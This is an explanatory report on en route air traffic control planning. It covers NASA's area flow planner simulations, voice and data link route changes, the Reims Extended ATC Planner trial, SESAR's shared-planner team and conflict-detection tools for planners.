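The last column is close to what happened in the sectors. The team without planners removed about two thirds of the overload, and the team with planners removed 87%. Across four 75-minute runs, the seven sectors had 2,100 minutes of sector time in total. If every overload had been by a single aircraft, a sector would have been over its limit for 1 minute in 6 with nobody in control, 1 in 19 with the team without planners, and 1 in 47 with the team with planners.

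The planners' effect was clear at 30 minutes, the near end of their range, where the overload count fell from 161 to 92. At 45 minutes the difference between the teams was not statistically significant, which suggests that the traffic manager working without planners had solved much the same problems. At 60 minutes, the traffic manager made a significant difference only when planners took over the nearer-term work. The significance tests call for some caution because they treat an overload that lasts ten minutes as ten separate events.

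The average number of predicted conflicts per run also fell, from 119 to 103 in heavy traffic and from 68 to 57 in storms. A predicted conflict is a pair of aircraft that the software expects to come too close, and controllers would normally separate them in time. With only four pairs of runs of each kind, neither drop was statistically significant. Smith and colleagues expect that more runs would have confirmed the reduction, which is plausible because the drop was similar in both kinds of scenario.

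The planners made the controllers' job easier and kept more aircraft out of storms, but they did not measurably reduce the distance flown. In heavy traffic, routes grew by an average of 3.5 nautical miles without planners and 3.9 with them. In storms, they grew by 27.3 nautical miles without planners and 25.2 with them. Neither difference was significant.

### The cost in telephone calls

The average number of calls between two people rose from 34.5 per run to 92.1 when the planners joined. The average call shortened from 48 seconds to 36, but total call time still rose. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 28 minutes of calls per run without planners and 55 minutes with them.

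A larger team has more pairs of people who may need to talk to each other. Without planners, the simulation had two traffic managers and two supervisors, counting the retired controllers who played these roles for the surrounding airspace. Those four people could form six pairs. Adding four planners doubled the team to eight, which could form 28 pairs. Many of the new calls were between planners.

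Time spent on the telephone varied across the team. Planners spent less than 22% of each run on calls and the area supervisor less than 15%, although the supervisor received more than twice as many calls as before. The Kansas City traffic manager spent about 40% of the time on calls, or half an hour of a 75-minute run. Smith and colleagues doubt whether this left enough time for the manager's other work.

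The traffic manager spent about as long on calls without the planners, so they did not cause all of this load. With the planners, calls with the area supervisor fell by about half and calls with the supervisor for the western sectors almost stopped, but calls with the planners replaced them. The planners had taken over part of the traffic manager's planning, but the traffic manager still had to coordinate it. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult), the traffic manager rated coordination with the supervisor at 1.4 and with the planners at 2.8.

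The participants identified the traffic manager and the area supervisor as possible bottlenecks. A planner who wanted to discuss a route with a tactical controller had to explain it to the supervisor, who then explained it to the controller.

The layout of the simulation made these problems worse. The 2006 study had suggested that planners could work away from the rest of the team, so Smith and colleagues tested this by separating the participants and having them talk only through the voice system. Nobody could point at a screen or ask the next person a quick question. If a change affected three people, someone had to set up a conference call or ring them in turn. The traffic manager and supervisor were also apart in the runs without planners, but separation causes more difficulty in a team with 28 possible pairs than in one with six. The researchers never ran the larger team in one room,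 so nobody knows how many of the 92 calls would still have been needed.

Some calls could have been avoided even at a distance. The participants thought they often discussed individual aircraft and routes when a general description would have been enough. The traffic manager and some of the planners also wanted a mark on the load table, such as a green bar through a red number, to show that someone was already working on the problem. Prevot and colleagues report that the mark would have saved time and kept several people from drawing up different plans for the same aircraft.

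### Where to seat an area flow planner

The participants generally wanted planners to sit closer to the people they worked with, but disagreed about which people they most needed to be near. Planners who sit together can see what the others are doing and are less likely to duplicate work. If they sit in the traffic management unit, the room from which a centre manages its flows, the traffic manager can direct them without a series of calls. They could also take over routine monitoring of sector loads, leaving the traffic manager free to think about the whole centre.

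Other participants wanted the planner on the control floor, near the tactical controllers, where the planner could see who was busy and who had time to carry out a change. One participant suggested that the planner could then discuss routes directly with the controllers and only keep the supervisor informed, which would remove one of the bottlenecks. Participants also thought that being visible would help the planner earn the controllers' trust. Trust matters because a controller may be asked to turn an aircraft for the sake of a sector 40 minutes away, when nothing on the radar display shows why.

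The best place to seat the planner probably depends on the problem. A storm that affects half the centre requires close work with the traffic manager, while an overload in two sectors is easier to solve beside the people who run them. Smith and colleagues also concluded that more than one arrangement might work well. In their follow-up simulation, they found that most of the planning could be done from the traffic management unit, with supervisors drawing up route changes much less often, but they did not compare this arrangement with seating a planner on the control floor.

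### Was it the planners or the extra people?

The team with planners did better on nearly every measure, but it also had four more people. Two of them worked full-time on the test sectors, which otherwise had a traffic manager, a supervisor and one tactical controller per sector. Adding two experienced people with good software would probably bring some improvement, whatever their job title.

A stricter test would have given the other team the same number of people in existing jobs, such as extra traffic managers or assistants to the controllers in the busiest sectors. The technical center's earlier experiment had kept staffing constant in this way.

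The results suggest that the extra people helped by planning, and not just by sharing the work. Overloads decreased in the period the planners covered, 30 to 60 minutes ahead, and more of the successful routes around storms came from planning positions. This is evidence that somebody should plan at that range, but it doesn't show that the person has to be a dedicated planner. A second traffic manager with the same tools and range might have done just as well.

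The team without planners also coped with scenarios designed to be unworkable without early rerouting. Its workload was medium, and it had far fewer overloads than if nobody had intervened. Participants said they liked the tools and the planning but saw no need for a new position. Smith and colleagues agreed that the benefits were too modest to justify one and suggested giving the work to existing traffic managers and supervisors.

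NASA's later research followed this advice, dropping the separate planner and renaming the work "flow-based trajectory management". But the follow-up simulation, which also introduced aircraft without data link, had a larger team than the 2009 simulation had used without planners. For four test sectors, Smith and colleagues used two traffic managers, a third to supervise them, and two area supervisors who shared an assistant. The 2009 team without planners had managed seven sectors with one traffic manager and one supervisor. The follow-up therefore did not test whether a centre could do the planning without extra staff.

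## How a planner's route change reaches the controller and the aircraft

A planner's new route relieves an overloaded sector only when a pilot flies it, and a busy tactical controller usually has to approve it first. In NASA's 2009 simulation, every aircraft had data link, so new routes reached pilots quickly. In the May 2010 follow-up, many pilots could receive instructions only by voice. In 2015, French controllers tried another way of receiving a planner's requests while handling live traffic.

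### A route change by data link

Suppose a planner wants to take a flight around a sector that will be overloaded in 40 minutes, and the flight has to turn in ten minutes to do so. In the 2010 simulation, the change would go through six steps:

1. The planner draws the new route on the screen. The turning points can be anywhere, because a data link message can carry their latitude and longitude.
2. The planning team agrees the change with the area supervisors, who tell their controllers what to expect.
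3. The planner sends the request to the tactical controller who currently has the aircraft. A pink box appears beside the flight's callsign.
4. The controller clicks on the flight to see the proposed route and checks it against nearby traffic, with help from the conflict software.
5. If the route is acceptable, the controller uses a single command to send it to the aircraft and update the ground computer's record of the flight.
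6. The pilot accepts the new route and the aircraft turns.

Pilots need some time to accept a route change in real operations. Crews should load the message into the aircraft's computer if they can, review and execute it, and then send their acceptance as soon as it is safe, according to the *Data Comm Program Monthly Operators Newsletter* (2026) from L3Harris, the FAA's data link contractor. Until the acceptance arrives, the controller can't be sure that the crew has agreed.

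### The same change by voice

If the aircraft had no data link, the planner's software moved each turning point to a nearby named waypoint so that the controller would not have to read coordinates over the radio. The request reached the controller in the same way, but the controller had to read the route to the pilot and then use a separate command to update the ground computer. If a controller forgets the update, the software keeps predicting conflicts along a route the aircraft has left. In real operations, the pilot also has to read the route back, according to *FAA En Route Domestic CPDLC*, guidance from ALPA, a pilots' union.

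The participants found the named waypoints too far apart. To get an aircraft past a storm, a controller might have to send it to a distant waypoint, then call again a few minutes later to shorten the route. One controller preferred to steer aircraft around the storm with headings, but then had to remember to put them back on course. Either way, one request from a planner could require two radio calls, and the controller had to remember to make the second.

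Voice is still necessary because data link is not always available. The FAA (2024) had data link running at 19 en route centres by the end of 2024 and counted 8,707 aircraft equipped to use it there. But in a group of equipped aircraft from eight US airlines, 16% had data link that worked but needed a fix, and on another 3% it did not work. In June 2026, L3Harris reported that the New York and Washington centres had temporarily stopped sending en route messages to aircraft.

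By either method, three people can hold up the change.

| Person | How they might delay it | How they might alter it | Why they might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area supervisor | Waits for a quieter moment | Suggests other flights | The controllers are too busy |
| Tactical controller | Deals with a conflict before opening the request | Adjusts the route to fit nearby traffic | The route causes a conflict, or the problem has gone away |
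| Pilot | Needs time to review the route, or misses a call | Asks for a different route or level | The route is unclear, or leads into bad weather |

A planner whose route change is refused knows to try something else. A delay can do more harm, because the flight may pass the last point at which the turn would have helped.

### NASA's simulation with mixed equipment

The 2010 study was much smaller than the 2009 study. It had six participants from FAA facilities, two working as tactical controllers, two as area supervisors and two as traffic managers. Retired controllers filled the other positions. The test airspace was four high-altitude sectors in the east of Kansas City Center. Each sector had a tactical controller and usually a D-side. The researchers added the D-sides because aircraft without data link create more work.

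The team completed eight one-hour runs that combined storms with heavy traffic. About 10% of the aircraft had data link in two runs, 50% in four and 90% in two. To get these levels, the researchers divided each set of flights into two groups and swapped the equipment between them, so every flight had data link in half of its runs. Differences in how aircraft with and without data link fared therefore can't be due to one kind having easier routes.

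### Who accepted the requests?

The participants and retired controllers sent 1,595 requests for a change of route or level, 1,026 of them for aircraft without data link. The receiving controllers carried out 1,574, or nearly 99%. Smith and colleagues treat this as evidence that the method is feasible for aircraft with and without data link, but the figure looks less impressive when the requests are broken down by recipient.

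| Receiving sectors | Requests from planning positions | Requests from controllers | Carried out | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four test sectors | 63 | 166 | 218 | 10 | 1 |
| Surrounding sectors | 1,297 | 69 | 1,356 | 0 | 10 |

Most requests went to retired controllers in the surrounding airspace, who did not have to resolve conflicts or keep aircraft out of storms. They had little reason to refuse, so the simulation, like the 2006 comparison, did not test whether busy upstream controllers would agree.

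The controllers in the test sectors had traffic to separate, but planners sent them only 63 requests in eight hours, or about two per sector per hour, and they rejected one. The other nine rejected requests went from a D-side to the tactical controller in the same sector, and the D-side cancelled five of them. The usual reason was that the problem had disappeared or someone had found a better solution. This shows that the controllers could handle an occasional request from a planner, but it doesn't show how they would respond to one every few minutes.

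The controllers used the system more among themselves. In the two sectors where FAA participants were the tactical controllers, D-sides prepared 50 route changes for aircraft without data link and sent them to the tactical controller to read out. Both tactical controllers were happy for the D-side to send data link instructions directly to aircraft, but only the tactical controller spoke on the radio.

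### Less work with more data link

Everyone rated their workload every five minutes. Tactical controllers and D-sides reported a lower workload each time the share of aircraft with data link rose, even though more aircraft flew through the sectors at 50% and 90% than at 10%. Supervisors and traffic managers reported a lower workload only at 90%.

After each run, the six participants also completed a version of the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and success. They rated the busiest part of the run. Each row below shows averages for two people on a scale from 1 (low load) to 7 (high load).

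| Position | 10% with data link | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical controllers | 4.42 | 4.06 | 2.46 |
| Area supervisors | 2.75 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Traffic managers | 3.25 | 2.94 | 2.42 |

Acceptability ratings were high, with 41 of 48 between 8 and 10 on a version of the CARS scale. The seven lower ratings all came from runs in which 10% or 50% of aircraft had data link. Participants blamed these ratings on storms, the amount of traffic or the number of aircraft without data link, not on the planning method.

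The 10% and 90% runs are the best to compare because they used the same flights. The 50% runs had different traffic, which would have produced more conflicts even with nobody in control. This makes it hard to say why participants found the 50% runs the most frustrating. A mixture of aircraft may itself be confusing because the controller has to keep switching between two procedures, or the traffic may just have been harder.

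The controllers' typing errors suggest that mixing voice and data link aircraft was at least part of the problem. In seven cases, a controller seems to have used the command for voice aircraft on an aircraft that had data link. The two commands differed by one letter, but the wrong one updated the ground computer without sending anything to the aircraft. Six of these errors happened in the 50% runs, which made up half the simulation. But the evidence is weak, because four of the seven came from the same controller's position.

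### Moving the harder aircraft first

The researchers asked planners and controllers to give priority to aircraft with data link, a policy known as "best equipped, best served". The policy rewards airlines for buying the equipment. It can also reduce the number of route changes needed to relieve a busy sector, because moving an aircraft that needs voice calls out of the sector saves the controller more work than moving one with data link.

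The planners were initially inclined to move aircraft with data link first, because they were easier to reroute. Without a rule against this, airlines that had paid for data link might have ended up with more detours. The planners soon got used to moving aircraft without data link first, and their complexity display gave those aircraft extra weight. If aircraft with data link were about to push a sector over its limit, the traffic managers sometimes chose not to reroute them.

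Over the eight runs, the test sectors handled 1,938 aircraft with data link and 1,688 without, though the original flight plans would have sent equal numbers through. Across the whole simulation, aircraft without data link flew an average of 1.9 nautical miles farther than planned, and those with it flew 0.7 farther. The widely spaced waypoints caused part of this difference, so the priority rule doesn't explain all of it.

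Controllers mostly applied the rule too, moving the aircraft without data link in 108 of the 131 conflicts they resolved between an aircraft with data link and one without. In most of the exceptions, the aircraft without data link was under another controller or off the edge of the display, or the aircraft with data link was already changing level. In a few urgent conflicts, controllers seem to have chosen the aircraft with data link because it was quicker to move. Smith and colleagues think real controllers would do the reverse and use voice in an emergency, because they would hear at once that the pilot had understood.

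### The Extended ATC Planner at Reims

SESAR's Extended ATC Planner worked from a central position. DSNA developed the role with its high-altitude control centre at Reims and assessed it in several live trials. One ran from 16 to 21 June 2015, according to ATC Network's *The Extended ATC Planner (EAP)*.

The planner looked for "hotspots", places where traffic would soon be too heavy or complex, and chose a few flights whose route or level could be changed to relieve them. Under the older paper method, a flow manager took each proposal to the controller and waited there for an answer. The new system sent it to the controller's display as an asynchronous message, so the controller could reply when there was time. It also notified every controller on duty of the hotspots, and sent each proposal to both the sector that would lose traffic and the one that would gain it.

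Controllers said the proposals fitted their workload and were easier to carry out because they were conflict-free. They also felt less pressure without the flow manager beside them. The SESAR Joint Undertaking reports that the centre could use more of these short-term measures, and use them more accurately, which reduced the need for restrictions that delay flights. Controllers worked slightly fewer hours in total when the planner was on duty. It isn't clear whether this total includes the planner's own hours, which could cancel out a small saving.

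These results are hard to judge because nobody can run the same day's traffic twice. The SESAR Joint Undertaking warns that differences in weather, staffing and the state of the operational system affect live-trial results, and that researchers can correct for these differences only when they can measure them. A quiet week or an extra controller on the roster could explain a slight fall in hours. The gains are also reported without figures. But the controllers at Reims were responsible for real passengers, so their willingness to accept a proposal means more than that of a retired controller in a simulation.

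After the 2015 trial, DSNA planned to start introducing the system at Reims in early 2016. *Dynamic ATFCM*, a DSNA leaflet from March 2018, shows a flow manager there using a new planning tool, but describes messages between the tool and the controllers' positions as a future improvement. The ATM Master Plan gives the end of 2023 as the date for initial operation of a basic version of the planner's role in Europe, and the end of 2027 for full operation. The link to the controller seems to have taken longer to introduce than the planner's software.

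### Why controllers accept someone else's plan

Controllers are more likely to accept a plan that they can check quickly and answer when they have time. The comments from Reims support both points and fit the NASA study, where the controller could test the request and send it on without redrawing the route. Letting controllers answer later is in some tension with quick checking, because a proposal that was free of conflicts when the planner sent it may not be after five minutes in a queue. The controller still has to check it when opening it.

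Controllers also want to know the reason for a route change. One of NASA's participants found it easy enough to move the more awkward aircraft on request, but said that on a real control floor they would want to understand why. The hotspot messages at Reims may have helped, since a controller who already knows that a nearby sector is about to be overloaded can see the reason for a detour.

The strongest objections in NASA's final discussion were about authority. A retired controller who had worked as a traffic manager expected "severe resistance" to the priority rule, and imagined a controller's reply: "You're telling me who I have to turn." One of the FAA traffic managers agreed, saying that planners could favour some aircraft well in advance, but that the controller had to choose which one to move once a conflict was close. Another speaker said the participants who followed the rule in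 the simulation were mostly supervisors who had come to help with research. They moved the less convenient aircraft in 108 of 131 conflicts, which ordinary controllers might not have done.

Someone also has to judge whether the controller has time for a request, and data link can make this harder. Supervisors are used to telling how busy a controller is from the speed and tone of their voice, but they could no longer rely on this with 90% of aircraft on data link. One supervisor liked to draw routes at a large planning station in the corner of the room, and once noticed too late that a controller needed help. The other stayed at a smaller desk in the middle of the room to watch the controllers.

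## How one planner serves two tactical controllers

The planner in SESAR's 1P-2T team has a more familiar job than the planners at Kansas City and Reims, but does it for two tactical controllers instead of one. The main argument for the team is that a centre splitting a combined sector normally adds both a second tactical controller and a second planner, even if it only needs the tactical controller.

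### Three controllers where the choice was two or four

As traffic increases in a combined sector, the tactical controller may reach their workload limit while the planner still has time to spare. The tactical controller has to watch each aircraft for as long as it is in the sector, but most of the planner's work on a flight concerns its entry and exit. Splitting the sector relieves the tactical controller but can leave two planners with too little to do.

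A third option is to split only the tactical work. The illustrative figures below assume that one tactical controller can handle 11 aircraft at once in the combined sector, and that one planner can support two tactical controllers handling up to 17 aircraft between them.

| Aircraft in the two sectors at once | Controllers without a shared planner | Controllers with a shared planner |
|---|---|---|
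| Up to 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 to 11 | 2 | 3 |
| 12 to 17 | 4 | 3 |
| 18 or more | 4 | 4 |

The shared planner is useful in the two middle ranges, but saves a controller only in the higher one. With 12 to 17 aircraft, the sectors would have to be split anyway, and sharing a planner means they need three controllers instead of four. With 9 to 11, one team of two could still manage the combined sector, but its tactical controller would be close to the limit. Because a shared planner means that splitting the sector takes only one more person, a supervisor can split it sooner, which makes the work easier but uses three controllers instead of two.

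So a pair of sectors that spent five hours a day in the higher range and two in the lower one would save five controller-hours and use two extra, a net saving of three. The saved hours are useful only if they come in long enough blocks. A planner who is free for 20 minutes can't go home, but might take a break or help to open another sector.

The team can also increase capacity when a centre is short of staff. With only three controllers available and no shared planner, the supervisor has to keep the sectors combined and may have to restrict traffic to 11 aircraft. With a shared planner, the same three controllers could handle up to 17.

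### At the outer boundaries

At the outer boundaries of the pair of sectors, the shared planner coordinates with neighbouring planners as usual. It proposes a level for each flight leaving the pair, which the next planner can accept, revise or refuse, and it answers proposals for flights entering the pair in the same way.

A shared planner knows more when answering. In the earlier example of a proposed climb from flight level 340 to 360, a shared planner would have seen the other aircraft in East before planning the crossing. The planner can check a flight's path through both sectors before accepting it into the first, and can ask for a different entry level if there is a problem in the second.

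### At the internal boundary

*ATC18 — Multi-Sector Planning En-route*, a page on the European ATM Master Plan's eATM Portal, describes the team as needing no entry or exit coordination inside the planner's airspace, which is true in that no second planner has to agree. But in the "co-ordinated boundaries" version, which SESAR developed furthest, every flight still needs a definite level at the internal boundary.

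A standing agreement may already fix the level at which a flight passes from one tactical controller to the other. Otherwise the planner chooses it alone, without making an offer or waiting for a reply. Either tactical controller can then change it until the flight is transferred. This leaves the final decision to the people who can see what the aircraft are doing now. The planner may have chosen the level ten minutes earlier, before a pilot asked to avoid turbulence or another aircraft climbed more slowly than expected.

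An amendment avoids a negotiation only if its effects stay within the pair of sectors. Suppose a flight is at flight level 300, and the planner has arranged for it to cross from West to East at 340 and leave East at 360. West's tactical controller finds other traffic in the way and changes the crossing level to 300. East's tactical controller must then arrange a climb of 6,000 feet instead of 2,000. At 1,000 feet a minute and 450 knots, the climb takes 45 nautical miles instead of 15. If the flight crosses only 40 miles of East, it cannot reach 360 before it leaves, and the planner has to renegotiate the exit level with the next sector.

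The planner therefore needs to notice amendments that the two tactical controllers are free to make. In a conventional team, East's planner would hear about the change because West's team would have to ask for it. The shared planner has to see it on the display or be told about it, and may be on the telephone about another flight at the time.

### Moving the difficult part of a flight

The internal level also determines which tactical controller handles a climb or descent. If the flight from 340 to 360 crosses the internal boundary at 340, East's tactical controller has to fit the climb in, and if it crosses at 360, West's does. The planner can keep the flight at 340 in West when West is full of crossing traffic, and have it climb there when East is busier.

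A shared planner is responsible for both sectors and can give the work to whichever tactical controller has more time. Two separate planners could make the same choice, but each would be protecting a different controller. East's planner has little reason to accept a climb that could have happened in West, and might not know how busy West is.

This works well for an isolated peak but helps little when both sectors are full, because a controller still has to handle the climb. If the planner always sends the awkward flights to the quieter sector, that sector may soon be harder to control than the other, even with fewer aircraft. The planner also has to judge how busy two people are at once. If one controller asks for help more readily, the other could end up with more than a fair share of the work.

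Later SESAR work would have let the planner move the boundary as well. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, describes a planner who can adjust the internal boundaries to balance workload between the tactical controllers. Moving a boundary can transfer many flights at once, whereas changing a level moves part of the work on one flight. The boundary change is also more disruptive, because it leaves some aircraft on the wrong radio frequency and the levels chosen for the old boundary may no longer make sense.

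A definite internal level also has a drawback for the aircraft. According to CORDIS, dividing airspace into sectors leads controllers to climb and descend aircraft in steps. A flight may stop climbing at flight level 340 only because that is its agreed level at the boundary, even though the air above is clear. The shared planner can choose the level more sensibly than two planners who each see only part of the situation, but the flight still has to meet it unless someone changes it. SESAR's "collaborative control" was an attempt to avoid this drawback.

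### How many flights does the shared planner have?

A planner with two sectors doesn't necessarily have twice as many flights, because some flights concern both sectors. The number is:

planner's flights = *N*₁ + *N*₂ − *N*₁₂

*N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of flights that concern the first and second sectors, and *N*₁₂ is the number that concern both. Subtracting *N*₁₂ avoids counting those flights twice.

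Suppose two sectors each have 12 flights in half an hour. If 2 of the flights concern both sectors, the shared planner has 12 + 12 − 2 = 22 flights. If 10 do, the planner has 14. Each tactical controller has 12 flights in both cases, so the planner's number of flights can't be worked out from the two sectors' traffic counts alone.

The number of flights is only a rough guide to the planner's work, because a shared flight still needs a level at the internal boundary. In a simplified case, every flight enters and leaves through an outer boundary, each shared flight crosses the internal boundary once, and no standing agreements apply.

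| | 2 shared flights | 10 shared flights |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's flights | 22 | 14 |
| Agreements with other planners | 44 | 28 |
| Internal levels to choose | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 46 | 38 |

A planner with only one of these sectors would make 24 agreements, 12 for entries and 12 for exits. With 10 shared flights, the shared planner would have only a sixth more work if choosing an internal level took no time, and nearly 60% more if it took as long as an agreement with another planner. With 2 shared flights, the work would almost double in either case.

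The same arithmetic helps explain why a tactical controller can be overloaded when a planner is not. Suppose each flight spends 15 minutes in each sector it enters. The two sectors contain an average of 12 aircraft at once, whether they share 2 flights or 10, because a shared flight stays in the pair twice as long as an unshared one. A single tactical controller for the combined sector would have to watch all 12. The planner's work depends much more on the number of flights and boundaries, and falls as more flights are shared. A pair with many shared flights can therefore need two tactical controllers while one planner can handle both sectors.

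### Which sectors make a good pair

The best pairs of sectors for one planner share a lot of traffic, most of which crosses the boundary between them without difficulty. Adjacent sectors share most of their flights when the main routes run from one into the other. But they share almost none when the routes run parallel to the boundary, and the planner then has to arrange two separate streams of traffic.

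When one sector is above the other, the flights they share are mainly those climbing or descending, along with some that fly close to the dividing level, because a flight in level cruise normally stays in one sector. There may be very few shared flights far from any major airport and many above the climb and descent routes of a large one. They take more thought than cruising flights between side-by-side sectors, for which the internal level is often just the level the aircraft already has. The planner has to consider where a climbing or descending aircraft will pass through the dividing level and what is flying above and below it.

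Ten shared flights could therefore reduce the planner's workload much more when the two sectors are side by side than when they are stacked. In the table's terms, the workload would be closer to 28 agreements for the side-by-side pair and closer to 38, or even higher, for the stack.

The layout also affects the planner's display. Two sectors side by side need a wider map, on which aircraft appear closer together. Stacked sectors fit on the same map as a single sector, but the planner may have to show twice as many levels and sort out overlapping labels. Filtering software can help with stacked sectors more easily than with a wide map.

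Stacked sectors have one advantage if the planner can adjust the boundary between them, because raising the dividing level by 1,000 feet is easy to describe and to show. Moving the boundary between side-by-side sectors could make it cut across routes in awkward places, so a centre would probably prepare a few alternative boundaries in advance.

The timing of traffic also matters, because two sectors that feed the same airport may get busy at the same time. Sectors along one route are less of a problem than they appear, because the planner can arrange a shared flight's whole passage before it enters the first sector. The planner therefore handles the wave of traffic once, before it reaches each tactical controller in turn.

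A pair of sectors can be suitable in the morning but not in the evening. If the wind moves the main routes north, or an airport changes runway, *N*₁₂ may fall sharply even though the two sectors handle as many flights as before. The centre would have to check each pair against different traffic patterns. This may be one reason the ATM Master Plan treats the team as a local objective, not something every centre should introduce.

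According to the eATM Portal's *ATC18 Multi-Sector Planning En-route* (2022), before a centre can use the team, its computer system must be able to link one planner's position to two adjacent tactical positions, and the centre must develop procedures and train its controllers. The dates for this work run from May 2019 to January 2030. The SESAR Joint Undertaking explains that better planning tools made the new procedures possible, and that without them, coordination for two sectors could easily be too much for one person.

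### Switching teams while the traffic keeps moving

SESAR's project did not test how controllers would switch into and out of the 1P-2T team during live traffic. This is a serious gap because the staffing argument depends on switching. The team is meant for hours when traffic is neither quiet nor very busy, so a centre would have to form it and break it up at least once on most days, often while traffic was increasing.

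When the supervisor adds a second tactical controller to a combined sector, some aircraft have to change frequency, and the first tactical controller has to tell the second what those aircraft are doing and what instructions they have been given. The planner now has a new internal boundary to manage and has to set a level for every flight that will cross it, unless a standing agreement provides one. If ten such flights are on the way, the planner could have ten extra decisions to make while both tactical controllers also have questions.

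If traffic keeps growing, a second planner has to join, and this handover may be harder. The shared planner has a single plan for both sectors and must pass half of it to someone who didn't help make it. The new planner needs to know which offers are still waiting for an answer and which flights cross at an unusual level to help one of the tactical controllers. At 20 seconds per flight, a briefing on 12 flights would last four minutes. In the sector pair with 22 flights in half an hour, about three more flights would need planning during the briefing.

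As traffic builds, a centre without a shared planner goes from two controllers to four in one step, while a centre with a shared planner may go to three first and so reorganise the work twice. If traffic rises from 11 aircraft to 18 in a quarter of an hour, there is little point in forming the three-person team. The supervisor would do better to call in both extra controllers at the start, but this requires a good forecast of how long traffic will stay at a level that suits three.

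The supervisor also needs a fourth controller who can arrive in time. If the controller freed by the shared planner is running another sector, the planner may have to keep supporting both tactical controllers after the workload becomes unmanageable. Keeping the freed controller nearby in reserve is safer but saves less staff time. Splitting the team early has a similar effect, because it shortens the period with only three controllers.

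Switching back as traffic falls should be easier because everyone has more time, but the remaining planner still has to take over flights that another planner arranged. If traffic rises again ten minutes later, the team will have made two handovers for almost no benefit. Centres that use 1P-2T daily presumably have rules about when to switch and how long to wait, and their records could show whether errors or workload increase around the handovers.

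The project also did not test the team in the airspace around airports, where one planner would support several tactical controllers. That work started late and produced only an initial description of how the team would operate. The en route results are hard to apply there because nearly all the traffic near an airport is climbing or descending, flights spend less time in each sector, and a change of runway can disrupt the plans for every flight at once.

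## Software that shortens the planner's coordination work

A shared planner has to answer offers for two sectors, so whether one person can do the job depends partly on how long each answer takes. NATS gave its planners new checking software for the 2012 London simulation, a full-scale exercise with controllers from several groups of London sectors. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the tactical controllers kept the prediction tools of iFACTS, which was already in full operation at the London Area Control Centre, and the planners received a set of support tools from another SESAR project. The researchers called this combination the "iFACTS Quick Win", presumably because half of it was already in use.

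### Checking an offer by level

When a London planner tested a level under the older method, the system highlighted every flight with a matching level. The planner then had to work out which, if any, would be a problem.

Two flights that will use the same level may do so 100 miles or 20 minutes apart, so matching levels is only a sensible first check. The planner had to find each highlighted flight on the display, follow its route to where it met the offered flight's route, and compare the times. If either aircraft was climbing or descending, the planner also had to judge where it would reach the level.

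This method suits a shared planner badly because the number of flights to check grows faster than the number of offers. Suppose two sectors share hardly any flights, and each sector's planner makes 20 tests in half an hour, with 5 flights highlighted each time. Each planner then has 100 flights to examine. A shared planner makes about 40 tests, and if each test covers both sectors, it highlights about 10 flights. The shared planner therefore has about 400 flights to examine, compared with 200 for the two separate planners combined.

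### Checking an offer by predicted path

The new software used medium-term conflict detection. It predicted each aircraft's position and level over time, then searched for flights that would come within 15 nautical miles of the offered flight without enough vertical separation.

For two aircraft at the same level and speed whose routes cross at right angles, the closest distance between them is:

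closest distance = *v* × *t* / √2

Here *v* is their speed and *t* is the time between their arrivals at the crossing point. At 450 knots, an aircraft covers 7.5 nautical miles a minute, so each minute between arrivals gives about 5.3 miles of separation. A 15-mile threshold therefore includes only flights that reach the crossing within about 2 minutes 50 seconds of each other. A flight that passes eight minutes earlier will come no closer than 42 miles, so the planner can ignore it.

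The threshold is three times the legal minimum of five miles, partly because predictions are uncertain. If the wind forecast is wrong by 15 knots, an aircraft will be nearly four miles from its predicted position after a quarter of an hour, and the other aircraft may be out of place too. The planner also wants to avoid adding to the tactical controller's work. Two aircraft that pass six miles apart are legally separated, but the tactical controller would probably have to keep checking them and might turn one to be safe.

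### Whose problem is it?

The new software filtered predicted conflicts by who was responsible for them, so planners saw only the ones that were theirs to solve. If two flights will meet after both have left East, for example, the next sector's planner should deal with them. If they are about to meet inside West, it is too late for planning and the tactical controller has to act.

Later SESAR work on the same tools gives explicit rules for a list called the Conflict Risk Display. According to SESAR Joint Undertaking, it divides the planner's problems into two groups:

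- A "coordination context risk" is an encounter predicted to happen inside the planner's area of responsibility.
- An "interest context risk" is an encounter in which only one of the two flights is inside that area.

The planner can usually solve the first kind by choosing a different level, but the second may require a call to a neighbour. Sharing a planner should turn some problems of the second kind into the first. Suppose a flight in West and another in East will pass close to each other near the boundary between the two sectors. Two separate planners would each be responsible for only one of the flights, while a shared planner is responsible for both and can move either.

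Filters based on boundaries can also fail when predictions are inaccurate. If the software predicts an encounter two miles beyond East but is off by four, the aircraft may meet inside East after the filter has hidden them from East's planner. The next planner might see the problem, but only if the two planners' filters overlap across the boundary.

### One offer, two checks

Suppose a neighbouring planner offers a flight that will pass through West and then East at flight level 340 and 450 knots. Six other flights in the two sectors are at the same level, and the old check would highlight all of them.

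| Flight | Path compared with the offered flight | Closest distance (nautical miles) | New check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Crosses at right angles in West, 1 minute earlier | 5 | Highlighted |
| B | Crosses at right angles in East, 2 minutes later | 11 | Highlighted |
| C | Crosses at right angles in West, 8 minutes earlier | 42 | Not highlighted |
| D | Flies a parallel route to the north | 25 | Not highlighted |
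| E | Flies the same route, 10 minutes ahead | 75 | Not highlighted |
| F | Crosses beyond East, after both have left | 5 | Not highlighted, because the next planner is responsible |

With the old check, the planner has to examine six flights to find the two that matter. A busy planner might stop at A, ask for a different level and never notice B. This does no harm if the new level avoids both flights. But if A later changes level and the neighbour offers 340 again, the planner may remember only the conflict with A and wrongly think 340 is free.

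The new check leaves A and B. The planner can then test 360, see whether anything is highlighted, and make a counter-offer. With the old check, testing 360 would have highlighted another set of flights to examine one by one. So the software saves the most time when the first level doesn't work, which is also when the negotiation takes longest.

### Three or four fewer flights to examine

During the 2012 simulation, the new check highlighted up to 17 fewer flights than the old one. The median reduction was 3 flights when planners tested an entry level and 4 when they tested an exit level.

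These savings are useful because planners repeat the task all day. If dismissing an irrelevant flight takes five seconds, the software shortens a typical entry test by 15 seconds and a typical exit test by 20. A planner with 22 flights in half an hour, who tests each flight once on entry and once on exit, would save nearly 13 minutes. This estimate is rough because the five seconds are an assumption, and experienced planners probably dismiss many flights at a glance. Multiplying a median by the number of flights also doesn't strictly give a total.

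The value of the reduction also depends on how many flights stayed highlighted. Cutting the number from four to one lets the planner see the answer almost at once, while cutting it from 15 to 12 still leaves a long search.

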